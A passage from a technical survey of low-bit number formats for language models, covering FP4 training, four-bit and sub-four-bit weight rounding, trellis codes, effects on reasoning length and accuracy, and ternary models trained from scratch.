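The higher loss barely affected these scores, except perhaps in code. NVIDIA suspects noise there because the score on one of the two coding tests dropped suddenly at the final checkpoint, but the other score also fell by 2.5 points. The engineers ran all of these tests in BF16, so the scores reflect the effect of training in four bits but not any further loss from serving the model in four bits.

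NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit*, which presents the same run, described four-bit training as still in the research phase. But soon afterwards, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported stable NVFP4 pretraining on up to 25 trillion tokens. This training used the chips' four-bit multipliers, whereas NVIDIA's earlier work had only simulated the rounding. In a test with a mixture-of-experts model, accuracy stayed close to that of the same model trained in BF16 throughout a run of 1 trillion tokens.

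The most informative comparison for shorter formats is between NVFP4 and MXFP4. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each format and in BF16. The final loss was about 1.5% above BF16 with NVFP4 and about 2.5% above it with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the NVFP4 loss. Blackwell multiplies the two formats at the same rate, so reaching that loss takes roughly 36% longer with MXFP4.

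The two formats differ only in their scales, which take up a quarter of a bit more per value in NVFP4. With NVFP4, the model needed about a quarter fewer training tokens to reach the same result. If a model is that sensitive to a small change in precision at 4.25 bits, a training format with three-bit elements would probably need new methods to stay competitive.

The 36% may change under other conditions, though, because it comes from one model size and one length of training, with a method that NVIDIA had developed for NVFP4. A later work, *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), claims in its subtitle to close the gap to BF16. Some developers also accept a less accurate format for other reasons. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek kept MXFP4 for the indexer so that the model would run on as many chips as possible, although other formats were more accurate in its own experiments.

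### The repairs behind these results

Plain rounding to FP4 fails in pretraining. When NVIDIA's engineers applied it to every linear layer, training diverged, meaning the loss stopped improving and rose. The good results depend on several corrective techniques, each of which recovers a different amount of the lost accuracy.

Smaller blocks recover the most accuracy. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, measured the ratio of the largest value in a block to the block's root-mean-square value in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B. In three quarters of cases, the ratio was at most 12 when a whole row or column of the matrix shared one scale, 2.96 in blocks of 32 and 2.39 in blocks of 16. With an integer format, the rounding step grows in proportion to this ratio, so halving the ratio gains one bit of precision. Going from a whole row to blocks of 32 therefore gains about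 two bits, while storing the scales adds only a quarter of a bit per value. Going on to blocks of 16 gains another 0.3 bits, barely more than the additional quarter-bit of storage.

The format of the scale also affects accuracy. In training, NVIDIA rounds MXFP4's power-of-two scales up to avoid clipping large values. If the largest value in a block is slightly above 3, the ideal scale is slightly above 0.5, and rounding up makes it 1. The largest value then rounds to 3, and the codes for ±4 and ±6 go unused. NVFP4's finer scales bring the largest value close to 6, so the block uses the full range.

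Rotations spread outliers across a block. The usual rotation, a Hadamard transform, multiplies a group of values by a matrix whose entries differ only in sign. For example, it turns the four values 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which are much easier to round with one scale. If software rotates both operands to match, the rotations cancel and leave the product unchanged.

The benefit of rotation depends on the format. Chen and colleagues compared NVFP4 with an integer format that has the same blocks and scales, and measured how far each one shifted the predictions of 12 models. NVFP4 did better on all 12 without rotation, but the integer format did better on all 12 with it. Rotation reduced the integer format's rounding error by the equivalent of about 0.2 bits and made NVFP4's slightly worse. This undercuts the claim in *INT4 vs FP4* that FP4 is objectively the better format. In NVIDIA's pretraining,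 the engineers used rotation only in the step that computes corrections to the weights, because it didn't help elsewhere.

A run succeeded only if its sensitive layers stayed in a wider format. In the 12-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA kept the first two and the last eight of 62 blocks in BF16, about 16% of the linear layers. Later tests suggested that keeping only the last four blocks in BF16 would have been enough. Which layers are sensitive depends on the model's design. In Nemotron 3 Nano, rounding one type of layer to NVFP4 turned up to 40% of its values into zeros, so NVIDIA kept that type in a wider format.

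Switching back to wider numbers late in a training run can also recover much of the lost accuracy. NVIDIA moved the forward pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training, which reduced the gap in loss from 1.5% to 0.5%. The switch moved only about 6% of the total computation to the wider format.

Two further techniques limit the damage that rounding does to gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes. The first, stochastic rounding, rounds 2.3 to 2 with a probability of 70% and to 3 with a probability of 30%, so that the errors average out. NVIDIA found it essential for gradients, but applying it to weights or activations made training diverge. The second gives each 16-by-16 block of weights a single scale, so that the weights round to the same values in the forward and backward passes. In the 12-billion-parameter run, removing either technique increased the loss.

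The most effective way to recover accuracy lost to rounding in a finished model is to train it further with the rounding in place. In distillation, a common form of this training, the rounded model learns to imitate the original's output probabilities. Distillation helps most clearly below four bits, where there is more accuracy to recover. In a two-bit experiment in *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026), the model scored 43% on MATH-500 with the full method and 37% without the distillation step that readjusts the scales.

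### Four-bit weights in small models

With four-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the loss of accuracy depends on the model's size and the rounding method. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, rounded the weights of reasoning models to INT4 with several methods. The simplest rounds each weight to the nearest value. The others, such as GPTQ and AWQ, choose the rounded values or the scales to reduce the error in the layer's output. The table gives the average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks and the change in chain-of-thought length.

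| INT4 rounding method | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B chain length | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Qwen3-30B chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BF16) | 72.5 | n/a | 74.8 | n/a |
| Nearest value | 61.2 | +42.5% | 75.6 | +43.0% |
| GPTQ | 71.6 | +12.0% | 74.6 | +3.7% |
| AWQ | 73.2 | +8.2% | 74.1 | +14.4% |
| HQQ | 70.7 | +6.0% | 77.3 | +3.9% |
| ParoQuant | 72.8 | +4.7% | not tested | not tested |

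Simple rounding lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 11 points but did not lower the 30-billion-parameter model's. The better methods kept the small model's average within two points of its BF16 score. These averages are imprecise because each benchmark had only 100 questions, or 30 for the mathematics contest AIME 2025. In a third model, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, every method lowered the AIME score by 13 to 20 points but raised the GPQA Diamond score by 6 to 14, which is hard to explain except as noise.

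Hard reasoning suffered first. Simple rounding reduced the small model's AIME score from 76.7 to 50, while its average on three general tests, two of them about everyday common sense, rose from 63.7 to 65.3. The general tests alone would not have revealed the damage. Sukthanker and Cameron found the same pattern at two bits, where variants within about a point of each other on standard tests differed by up to 15 points on MATH-500.

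### Longer chains of thought

The table also shows that simple rounding left Qwen3-30B's accuracy intact but made its chains of thought 43% longer, which accuracy scores don't measure. Each token takes fewer resources to generate with four-bit weights, but the model generates more of them to reach the same answer.

Lian and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.2 to 1.4 times per token from INT4 weights. At a speedup of 1.3 times, a chain 4% longer takes a fifth less time, but one 43% longer takes a tenth more. In one of their tests, the small model took 285 seconds to finish a benchmark in BF16 and 292 seconds in INT4. Longer chains also occupy cache memory for longer. On a busy server running Qwen3-30B, lengthening the chains by 10% raised the 90th-percentile wait for a visible answer from 1,050 to 1,400 seconds.

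The effect is smaller on easy problems. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, with three runs per problem. Rounding the weights lengthened the model's reasoning by 2% to 3%, compared with a natural variation of about 19% between runs. This is compatible with Lian and colleagues' results on the same benchmark, where the better INT4 methods changed the length of Qwen3-4B's reasoning by −3% to +6%.

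Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, offer an explanation for the longer reasoning. They fed the same text to a model before and after rounding its weights to three bits, and compared the probabilities for each next token. The two versions agreed closely on mathematical symbols and differed most where the original was already uncertain. At those points the rounded model more often chose words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. The researchers then lowered the scores of 50 such words during generation, which shortened the chains of reasoning by 12% to 23% on average and mostly preserved accuracy. Software can therefore remove some of the extra reasoning without using more bits.

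### Four-bit activations, caches and long texts

In these studies, the largest accuracy loss that careful four-bit rounding failed to prevent occurred in a test with four-bit activations. Lotfi and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. Storing only the weights in four bits largely preserved its accuracy. When the weights, activations and key-value cache were all in four bits, its score on MATH-500 fell from 85.6% to 66.4%, and its reasoning chains grew from 5,200 to 8,000 tokens. The loss was small when all three were in eight bits.

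That drop meant that wrong answers rose from 72 to 168 out of 500. In 64 of the 168, up from 19 of the 72, the model had found the right answer and then abandoned it. Nearly half of the additional errors were therefore failures to stop at the right answer, and the rest were mistakes in reasoning, arithmetic or format.

R1 itself lost no accuracy on the same benchmark with four-bit weights and activations. However, the full R1 is hundreds of times larger, and NVIDIA used NVFP4's small blocks and did not mention rounding the cache. The tests differ in too many ways to show why R1 did better. Size probably matters, since larger models generally lost less in both groups' experiments.

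Errors build up more over long texts, especially in numbers that the model keeps updating. Some newer models replace part of attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that they revise after every token. In *STEPQuant* (2026), a Kimi model with this state rounded uniformly to four bits got almost none of the AIME problems right. It wrote 63,400 tokens on average, close to the limit of 65,536. The paper's own four-bit method, which accounts for when and where errors matter, kept the model's reasoning close to its normal length.

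There are fewer direct measurements of the loss for long prompts. *MLIPS* describes serving DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a limit of about 1 million tokens and four-bit expert weights, but an FP8 main cache. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek moved the main cache to FP4 after training the model for it, but left the sliding-window cache, which covers only the most recent tokens, in FP8 because rounding harmed it more.

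Huang and colleagues estimate that NVFP4 reduces accuracy by roughly 1% on many tasks. This is a fair estimate for four-bit weights in models with 30 billion parameters or more, provided the rounding is careful. For four-bit activations, the evidence comes from very large models such as R1 and from models that their makers trained in the format, and even these keep some layers in wider formats. A small model rounded to four bits throughout after training can lose far more accuracy, leaving little to give up for a three-bit format.

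## What is lost when trained weights are rounded below four bits

Weights are the easiest numbers in a model to store in fewer than four bits, because software can round them carefully in advance. Information theory limits how accurate the rounded weights can be, and that limit is a useful starting point because it applies to every possible format.

### The least possible error

If weights follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², a format that uses K bits per value has a mean squared rounding error of at least σ² × 4^(−K). Removing one bit per value therefore multiplies this lower bound by four.

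Real weights are only roughly Gaussian, but applying a Hadamard rotation to both sides of the weight matrix brings them much closer to Gaussian. Each entry becomes a signed sum of all the original entries, and sums of that many terms are nearly Gaussian.

*Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (Balın, 2026) uses the bound to score formats in effective bits, calculated as −log₄(D/σ²), where D is the measured squared error. A perfect four-bit format would score 4. A four-bit format that scores 3 wastes one bit, because its error is as large as that of a perfect three-bit format.

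| Bits per value | Least possible error, as a share of the variance | Effective bits, best value-by-value format | Effective bits, trellis code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39% | 3.36 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 1.56% | 2.43 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 6.25% | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The value-by-value column is for a format whose values are placed to minimize the error for Gaussian data. FP4 and INT4 score lower, at 3.15 and 3.14, because their values are placed less well. FP4's error is 1.27% of the variance, more than three times the minimum for four bits.

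Block scales help a little on this measure. MXFP4 scores 3.16 at 4.25 bits per value, and NVFP4 scores 3.39 at 4.5 bits. Block scales mainly help with outliers, which the rotation has already removed, so these scores don't show how the two formats perform on unrotated weights. An integer format with NVFP4's blocks and scales scores 3.53, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that integers do better than FP4 after rotation.

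The last column of the table is for a trellis code, which encodes many values jointly. At three bits it scores 2.94, 0.21 below plain FP4, so its squared error is about a third larger than FP4's. The best three-bit format that encodes each value separately has 2.7 times FP4's error. By this measure, a chip using a trellis code could store weights in three bits with nearly the precision of FP4.

But that gain is available only once. At four bits the trellis code is already within 0.07 bits of the limit, so a better code could not make up for losing a second bit. Going from three bits to two multiplies the error by about four in any format.

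### How a trellis code works

Formats that encode each value separately waste bit patterns on combinations that hardly ever occur. Two four-bit numbers have 256 combinations, including some in which both numbers are extreme, which is very rare in Gaussian data. A joint code can use those bit patterns for more common combinations.

A joint code can list its allowed combinations of values in a codebook, but the codebook grows exponentially with the number of values. At two bits per value, a codebook for eight values has 65,536 entries, and one for 16 values would have more than four billion. *QTIP* (Tseng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a trellis code on blocks of 256 values. At two bits per value, its error was 6.9% of the variance, compared with 8.9% for an eight-value codebook and 11.8% for the best format that rounds each value separately. The lower limit is about 6.3%.

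A trellis code lets neighbouring values share bits. The decoder works out each value from the most recent L bits of the stream, called the state, although only K of those bits are new. Tseng and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny code that has one new bit per value and a two-bit state:

| State | Decoded value | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 00, 01 |
| 01 | 0.1 | 10, 11 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 00, 01 |
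| 11 | 0.3 | 10, 11 |

In the stream 0010110, the first two bits are 00, which gives 0.5. Moving along by one bit gives 01, or 0.1, and the remaining windows are 10, 01, 11 and 10, or 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The last bit of the stream equals the first, so the encoder can drop it and let the decoder wrap around to the start. The six values then take six bits. This format can represent four values, compared with two for an ordinary one-bit format, although only two are available at each step.

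Encoding takes more work than decoding because each choice restricts the next one. Suppose the numbers to encode are 0.42 and 0.8. The value nearest to 0.42 is 0.5, but its state, 00, can lead only to 0.5 or 0.1, so 0.8 would have to be rounded to 0.5. The encoder can instead round 0.42 to 0.3, whose state, 11, can lead to state 10, which represents 0.8 exactly. This reduces the total squared error from 0.096 to 0.014.

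The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method, finds the best sequence without trying them all. At each position it keeps only the best path to each state, because the later options depend only on that state. The computation grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of values.

Practical codes use 16-bit states. Storing a value for each of the 65,536 states takes 128 kilobytes, far too much to place beside every multiplier. Balın's code, Computed Permutation Trellis Coding (CPTC), needs only a 64-byte table. The decoder multiplies the state by two constants, adds the top six bits of the two products, and looks up the sum in the table. Like the total of two dice, the sum is usually near the middle of its range, so the ends of the table can hold the rare extreme values. Amazon, where Balın works, has built this decoder into its Trainium4 chip.

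The code needs long blocks to work well. At four bits, Balın measured 3.93 effective bits with blocks of 256 values and 3.92 with 128, but only 3.24 with 16, which is worse than the best value-by-value format. The search is fast enough for weights, since one GPU encodes the linear layers of an 8-billion-parameter model in under two minutes.

### Llama 3.1 at four, three and two bits

Balın tested whether lower error on Gaussian samples carries over to real models, using the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. He rounded only the weights and did no further training. To choose the codes, he used YAQA, a method from *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (Tseng, Sun and De Sa, 2025). YAQA is designed to preserve the output of the whole model, whereas GPTQ reduces the error in each layer's output.

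The table gives three measurements. Divergence (Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the rounded model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero if they are identical. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Zero-shot accuracy is the average score on five question-answering tests, mostly multiple choice, with no worked examples in the prompt.

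| Model | Bits per weight | Divergence | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on web text | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 0 | 6.50 | 8.02 | 71.4 |
| | 4 | 0.0095 | 6.57 | 8.09 | 71.3 |
| | 3 | 0.0387 | 6.80 | 8.30 | 70.5 |
| | 2 | 0.2202 | 8.24 | 9.63 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 0 | 3.52 | 6.46 | 77.1 |
| | 4 | 0.0227 | 3.64 | 6.50 | 76.9 |
| | 3 | 0.0845 | 3.95 | 6.62 | 76.6 |
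| | 2 | 0.3176 | 5.21 | 7.27 | 74.5 |

Rounding weights to three bits lowers zero-shot accuracy by less than one point in both models, while rounding to two bits lowers it by 4.0 points in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger one. Perplexity on web text also rises much more at two bits (20% and 13%, respectively) than at three (about 3%).

The divergence of the 70-billion-parameter model grows at a nearly steady rate, with no sign of a threshold below which the weights stop working. It grows 3.7-fold from four bits to three and 3.8-fold from three to two, close to the factor of four in the bound. Such steady growth can look like a sudden break if the first steps are too small for the tests to detect. The smaller model's divergence does accelerate somewhat, growing 4.1-fold and then 5.7-fold.

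Tseng and colleagues rounded the same 8-billion-parameter model to INT4, an ordinary four-bit format, with the same rotation. They measured a divergence of about 0.029 with YAQA and 0.038 with a method equivalent to GPTQ. Balın's figure of 0.039 with a three-bit trellis code is about a third higher than the YAQA result. It is practically equal to the GPTQ-equivalent result, so in that comparison a better code and a better rounding method together made up for a whole bit.

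The rounding method matters about as much as the code. When Balın rounded to the nearest available sequence of values instead of using YAQA, the four-bit divergence rose 3.5-fold to 0.034. That is almost as high as the three-bit divergence with YAQA.

Fine-tuning recovers some of the loss, mostly at two bits. As Tseng and colleagues rounded parameters, they adjusted the ones not yet rounded to compensate. In the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence from 0.241 to 0.147 at two bits, but only from 0.044 to 0.038 at three.

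Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and Balın acknowledges that newer models have superseded it. Those models might be harder to round, for example if they store more knowledge in each weight. He made one preliminary run on Qwen3.8-27B, which came out in August 2026 and uses a recurrent state instead of attention in three quarters of its layers.

| Bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B | Divergence | Perplexity on web text | Zero-shot accuracy |
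|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 6.80 | 74.1 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 6.82 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 6.87 | 73.8 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 7.19 | 73.4 |

This model barely loses accuracy even at two bits, but its divergence at four bits is more than twice that of the larger Llama model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of what this model loses, because it improved with rounding, from 7.69 to 7.09 at two bits. Balın found that the original model is overconfident on that text, and that making its predictions less sharp, without any rounding, lowered perplexity to 7.44.

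### Reasoning models at three bits

A multiple-choice test usually compares the probabilities of a few given answers, so a small change in the model affects the score only if a different answer becomes the most probable. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers, and it can go wrong at many of those tokens.

Lian and colleagues, who found little loss at four bits with careful rounding, also rounded Qwen3 models to three bits. The table shows the change from the 16-bit original, with the two averages in points.

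| Model and method | Six reasoning tests | Three general tests | Length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | −5.4 | −2.7 | +48.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, ParoQuant | −6.1 | −2.3 | +24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, HQQ | −17.0 | −1.0 | +292.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AWQ | −26.8 | −3.3 | +276.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, GPTQ | −0.1 | −1.7 | +19.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, AWQ | −6.4 | −4.3 | +32.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, HQQ | −10.4 | −2.3 | +60.1% |

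With HQQ, the small model lost only one point on the general tests but 17 on the reasoning tests. On one set of programming problems, its average chain of thought grew from 4,700 tokens to 54,000. Good results at four bits also did not predict good results at three, where AWQ fell from the best method for this model to the worst.

The larger model did much better, and its average reasoning score did not change measurably with GPTQ. In tests by Lotfi and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model lost 4.0% in average accuracy with three-bit AWQ. Across the 28 combinations of model and rounding method they tested, those that lost the most accuracy also tended to produce the longest reasoning.

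All the methods in the table round to formats that store each value separately. At three bits, such formats reach at most about 2.4 effective bits on Gaussian data. A three-bit trellis code has half the squared error, so the losses in the table are probably larger than those the best three-bit storage would cause.

### Reasoning models at two bits

At two bits, preserving reasoning requires further training. Sukthanker and Cameron's ThinkBit method represents each weight as a small integer multiplied by a scale shared by 128 weights. Each layer uses ternary, two-bit or three-bit integers, depending on its sensitivity to rounding. On Gaussian data, the error is 18.7% of the variance for ternary integers, 14.6% for two-bit integers and 3.8% for three-bit integers. Two-bit integers have four values instead of three, but the extra value reduces the error so little that the method mostly mixes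 ternary and three-bit layers. In the smallest model, three quarters of the weights became ternary.

Sukthanker and Cameron then trained the rounded models on 1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens of a mixture with many complete chains of reasoning. The table shows the scores and file sizes before and after the whole procedure.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Seven zero-shot tests | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
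| Qwen3-1.7B | 91.2 → 73.0 | 41.4 → 12.3 | 58.9 → 53.8 | 3.44 → 0.52 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.9 → 92.2 | 71.2 → 46.9 | 70.7 → 65.8 | 16.4 → 2.08 GB |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 → 94.8 | 73.6 → 57.7 | 74.3 → 69.9 | 29.5 → 3.74 GB |

The zero-shot average falls by four to five points at every model size, so it does not show that the smallest model has lost most of its ability to solve AIME problems. The largest model stays within three points of its original score on MATH-500, which is probably too easy for it, but loses 16 points on AIME.

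Part of the damage is that models more often fail to finish their reasoning. The original 1.7-billion-parameter model completed its reasoning on 99% of MATH-500 attempts, while two-bit versions without the additional reasoning data completed 55% to 88%. At 14 billion parameters, nearly all attempts finished.

The training on reasoning also shows that much of the initial loss is reversible. It raised the smallest model's MATH-500 score from 46.7 to 73.0 and the largest model's AIME score from 46.5 to 57.7, with no change in file size. But the original models did not receive the same training, so comparing the two-bit versions with them may understate the loss from rounding.

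These files use between 2.03 and 2.42 bits per parameter, counting everything in them. Many files labeled "two-bit" use more. For Qwen3-1.7B, a popular two-bit file called Q2_K uses 3.62 bits per parameter and scored 41.9 on MATH-500, while the corresponding three-bit file uses 4.37 and scored 84.3. For Qwen3-14B, the Q2_K file uses 3.12 bits per parameter, so it is effectively a test of three-bit storage. It scored 95.0 on MATH-500 and 63.0 on AIME, a harder test on which the original model scored about 11 points higher.

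*Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-30B labelled two-bit solved 20 of 40 hard MATH-500 problems, compared with 27 for the original and 26 for a four-bit version. But every expert in the two-bit version has its own codebooks, which bring the true storage to 7.23 bits per weight, so it would take up more memory than NVFP4.

### Whether zero-shot tests understate the loss

The measured loss depends on which zero-shot tests are used. In *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) rounded the trained model to about 1.64 bits per weight without retraining it. Its average accuracy fell from 64.5% to 54.7%. The loss was 3.3 points on a reading test and 4.4 on a test of common sense, but 15.4 on difficult school science questions and 17.5 on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects. An average weighted towards reading and common sense would have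 hidden most of the loss.

Divergence can overstate the damage because it counts every change as a loss, even a change from training that doesn't make the model worse. Google trained a version of its 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to work in INT4. Tseng and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.089 between this version and the 16-bit original, about as much as Balın found for the larger Llama model at three bits. Yet the INT4 version scored slightly higher than the original on zero-shot tests, 70.8 against 70.2.

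Measured by divergence, a three-bit trellis code preserves a model about as faithfully as ordinary four-bit rounding does. Divergence does not measure how well the model still reasons, and Balın reports no AIME scores or other long reasoning tests for the code. The closest available evidence is from formats that round each value separately, in which three-bit weights lowered a 30-billion-parameter model's reasoning scores by between 0 and 10 points, depending on the rounding method.

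## Models trained with ternary and one-bit weights

Quantization-aware training can produce weights far from the values they would have had in 16 bits, because the weights only have to work well together in the low-bit format. Ternary and one-bit (−1 or +1) weights can benefit most from this, because plain rounding reduces accuracy most at those widths.

### Training through the rounding

Training makes many tiny changes to a network's weights, but a weight that can only be −1, 0 or +1 can't change by a tiny amount. The software therefore also keeps a master copy of each weight as an ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit number, which training updates. At every step, the software recomputes the ternary weight from the master copy and uses the ternary weight to produce the model's output.

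Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, use a common rule for the rounding. The scale s is the mean of the weights' absolute values, and each master weight w becomes

s × round(clamp(w/s, −1, 1)),

where clamp moves anything beyond −1 or 1 to the nearer limit. Weights smaller than half the mean magnitude therefore become zero.

If four master weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and −0.6, their mean magnitude is 0.5. Dividing the weights by this mean gives 1.8, −0.2, 0.8 and −1.2, which clamp and round to the codes 1, 0, 1 and −1. The model then calculates with 0.5, 0, 0.5 and −0.5. For the inputs 1, 2, −1 and 1, the output is −0.5, whereas the master weights would give −0.3.

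Rounding complicates the update because it is a step function. It is flat except at the jumps, so a tiny change to a master weight has no effect on the output, and the weight's gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator instead computes the gradient for the rounded weight and applies it unchanged to the master weight. The software does this by computing w + (Q − w), where w is the master weight and Q is the rounded weight, and treating the bracketed term as a constant. The sum equals Q, but its slope with respect to w is 1.

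If raising the output reduces the loss at a constant rate of 1, the gradient for each weight is minus its input. With a step size of 0.1, a training step then adds a tenth of its input to each master weight.

| | Master weights | Scale | Codes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9, −0.1, 0.4, −0.6 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 1, −1 | −0.5 |
| After one step | 1.0, 0.1, 0.3, −0.5 | 0.475 | 1, 0, 1, −1 | −0.475 |
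| After two steps | 1.1, 0.3, 0.2, −0.4 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 0, −1 | 1.0 |

The first step changes none of the codes, but the master weights keep the update, which would otherwise be lost. The second step adds to it and flips two codes at once. The output then changes much more than the gradient predicted.

One-bit training works the same way but keeps only the sign of each weight. The starting codes would be 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the weight of −0.1 would become −0.5. That raises the squared error for the four weights from 0.19 to 0.34.

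When training ends, the software saves the codes and scales and discards the master weights. This reduces memory use when the model is served, but training still has to store the full-length master weights. Those weights aren't a better version of the model. When Malik and colleagues ran theirs directly, the model produced gibberish.

### The parts that stay wider

"Ternary" often describes only the matrices inside a model's layers. In *TernaryLM*, Nargund and Shukla (2026) kept 32-bit weights in the embeddings, which turn each token into a vector, and in the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. In their early experiments, rounding the embeddings had caused what they call "severe vocabulary collapse".

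The embeddings and output layer take up a large share of a small model. Malik and colleagues trained a model with 752 million parameters, of which about 254 million are 16-bit embeddings. Its file averages 6.47 bits per parameter, although the ternary weights need only 1.58 bits each. In the group's conversion of Qwen3-4B, the embeddings and output layer make up 17% of the parameters, and the group reports that the packed file shrank only from 8.29 to 3.96 GiB.

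Activations usually stay wider too. That conversion keeps them and the key-value cache in 16 bits.

### Ternary models trained from scratch

Ternary weights are older than large language models. *RoleQ* (Knittel, Helbling and Pfister, 2026) traces them back at least to work by Hwang and Sung in 2014. BinaryConnect, another early method, showed that weights of −1 and +1 were enough to classify small images. In 2023, BitNet applied such weights to language models. Its 2024 successor, BitNet b1.58, added zero as a third value and was named after the roughly 1.58 bits of information in a ternary weight. *RoleQ* credits it with showing that ternary models can match full-precision ones at scale.

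*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (Veldanda, 2026) summarises the larger studies that followed. The Spectra project trained ternary models with 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters from scratch. Its follow-up, Spectra 1.1, found that ternary models gain more from additional training data than from additional parameters. ParetoQ compared formats from one to four bits in models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. It got better results by training in full precision for about 90% of the training budget and in the low-bit format for the rest.

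All of these models are much smaller than the four-bit Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters. None of the three studies shows whether a ternary model would remain competitive at that size.

The claim of parity also depends on the baseline. The cleanest baseline is a full-precision model with the same design, data and training. Nargund and Shukla trained a ternary model and a matching full-precision model, each with 132 million parameters, for 15 passes over 12.9 million tokens of simple children's stories. On unseen stories, the ternary model's perplexity was 58.4 and the full-precision model's was 28.3.

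They argue that ternary weights prevent overfitting, because the twin overfitted, with a perplexity of 8.1 on its training stories, while the ternary model scored about the same on training and new stories. But the twin still predicted new stories far better, so the ternary model seems mostly to have learned less. They also report that the ternary model slightly beat DistilBERT, an older compressed model, at recognising paraphrases. Their table for that test omits the twin, so it doesn't show how much the ternary weights hurt performance.

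Veldanda retested an earlier report that a 60,000-parameter ternary model beat a full-precision transformer of equal size by 22%. The ternary model combined convolution, recurrence and attention, so the two models differed in design as well as precision. Veldanda reran the comparison with several transformer shapes and a full-precision version of the ternary design, using three random seeds for each.

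| Model, about 60,000 parameters | Loss after 16 million bytes | Loss after 130 million bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed design, ternary | 3.29 | 1.99 |
| Mixed design, full precision | 2.81 | 1.67 |
| Transformers, full precision | 2.84 to 3.48 | 2.14 to 2.20 |

After the short run, the ternary model did better than some of the full-precision transformers and worse than others. After the longer run, it did better than all three that Veldanda tested, but its loss was still 19.5% higher than that of the same design with full-precision weights. Its advantage over the transformers came from the design, and the ternary weights reduced that advantage.

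The effect of ternary weights also varied with the model's design. After the longer run, they raised the transformers' loss by 5% to 9% and a recurrent model's by 28%. The comparison favored the transformers, because 14% to 22% of their parameters stayed in full precision, against about 2% of the recurrent model's. The increase had been larger after the short run, at 21% for the best transformer shape, which fits Spectra's finding that ternary models benefit from more data. Models this small can't refute parity at billions of parameters, but they show how easily an unequal baseline can make ternary models appear to match full-precision ones.

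### Knowledge lost during training

Even a comparison with a properly matched higher-precision model may miss some differences if it uses only loss or multiple-choice tests. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) therefore counted the facts that a model had stored. They trained models of 2.5 million to 50 million parameters on invented biographies that each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender.

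They had drawn every value from a list of known length, so they knew how much information each fact held. A birth month, for example, is one of 12 and holds log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits. A model that gives the right month a probability of 1/12 has learned none of those bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1 has learned all of them. A probability below 1/12 gives a negative score. The model's knowledge capacity is the total number of bits learned about all the people, divided by the number of parameters.

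The biographies contained 2.25 bits of information per model parameter, slightly more than a 16-bit model can store, and each model trained on them 1,000 times. The low-bit models used 16-bit activations, a four-bit embedding table and a four-bit output layer. For all models, the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, followed the standard cosine schedule and fell gradually to a tenth of its peak. The table shows each model's capacity as a share of its 16-bit counterpart's.

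| Weights | 2.5M parameters | 10M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4 bits | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3 bits | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |
| Ternary perplexity, relative to the twin's | 1.39× | 1.41× | 1.58× | 2.88× |

For models with up to 25 million parameters, the ternary models' perplexity was only 1.4 to 1.6 times that of their twins, while their share of the capacity fell from 36% to 9%. Paudel and Sheshappanavar argue that a limit on what a ternary weight can hold would not produce this pattern. The number of parameters per person was about the same at every size, so such a limit should have given the same share throughout.

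During training, the 25-million-parameter ternary models reached a capacity of about 0.34 bits per parameter and then lost more than half of it. Training four times as long did not prevent this, because capacity fell at the same point in the schedule, when the learning rate had dropped to between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.
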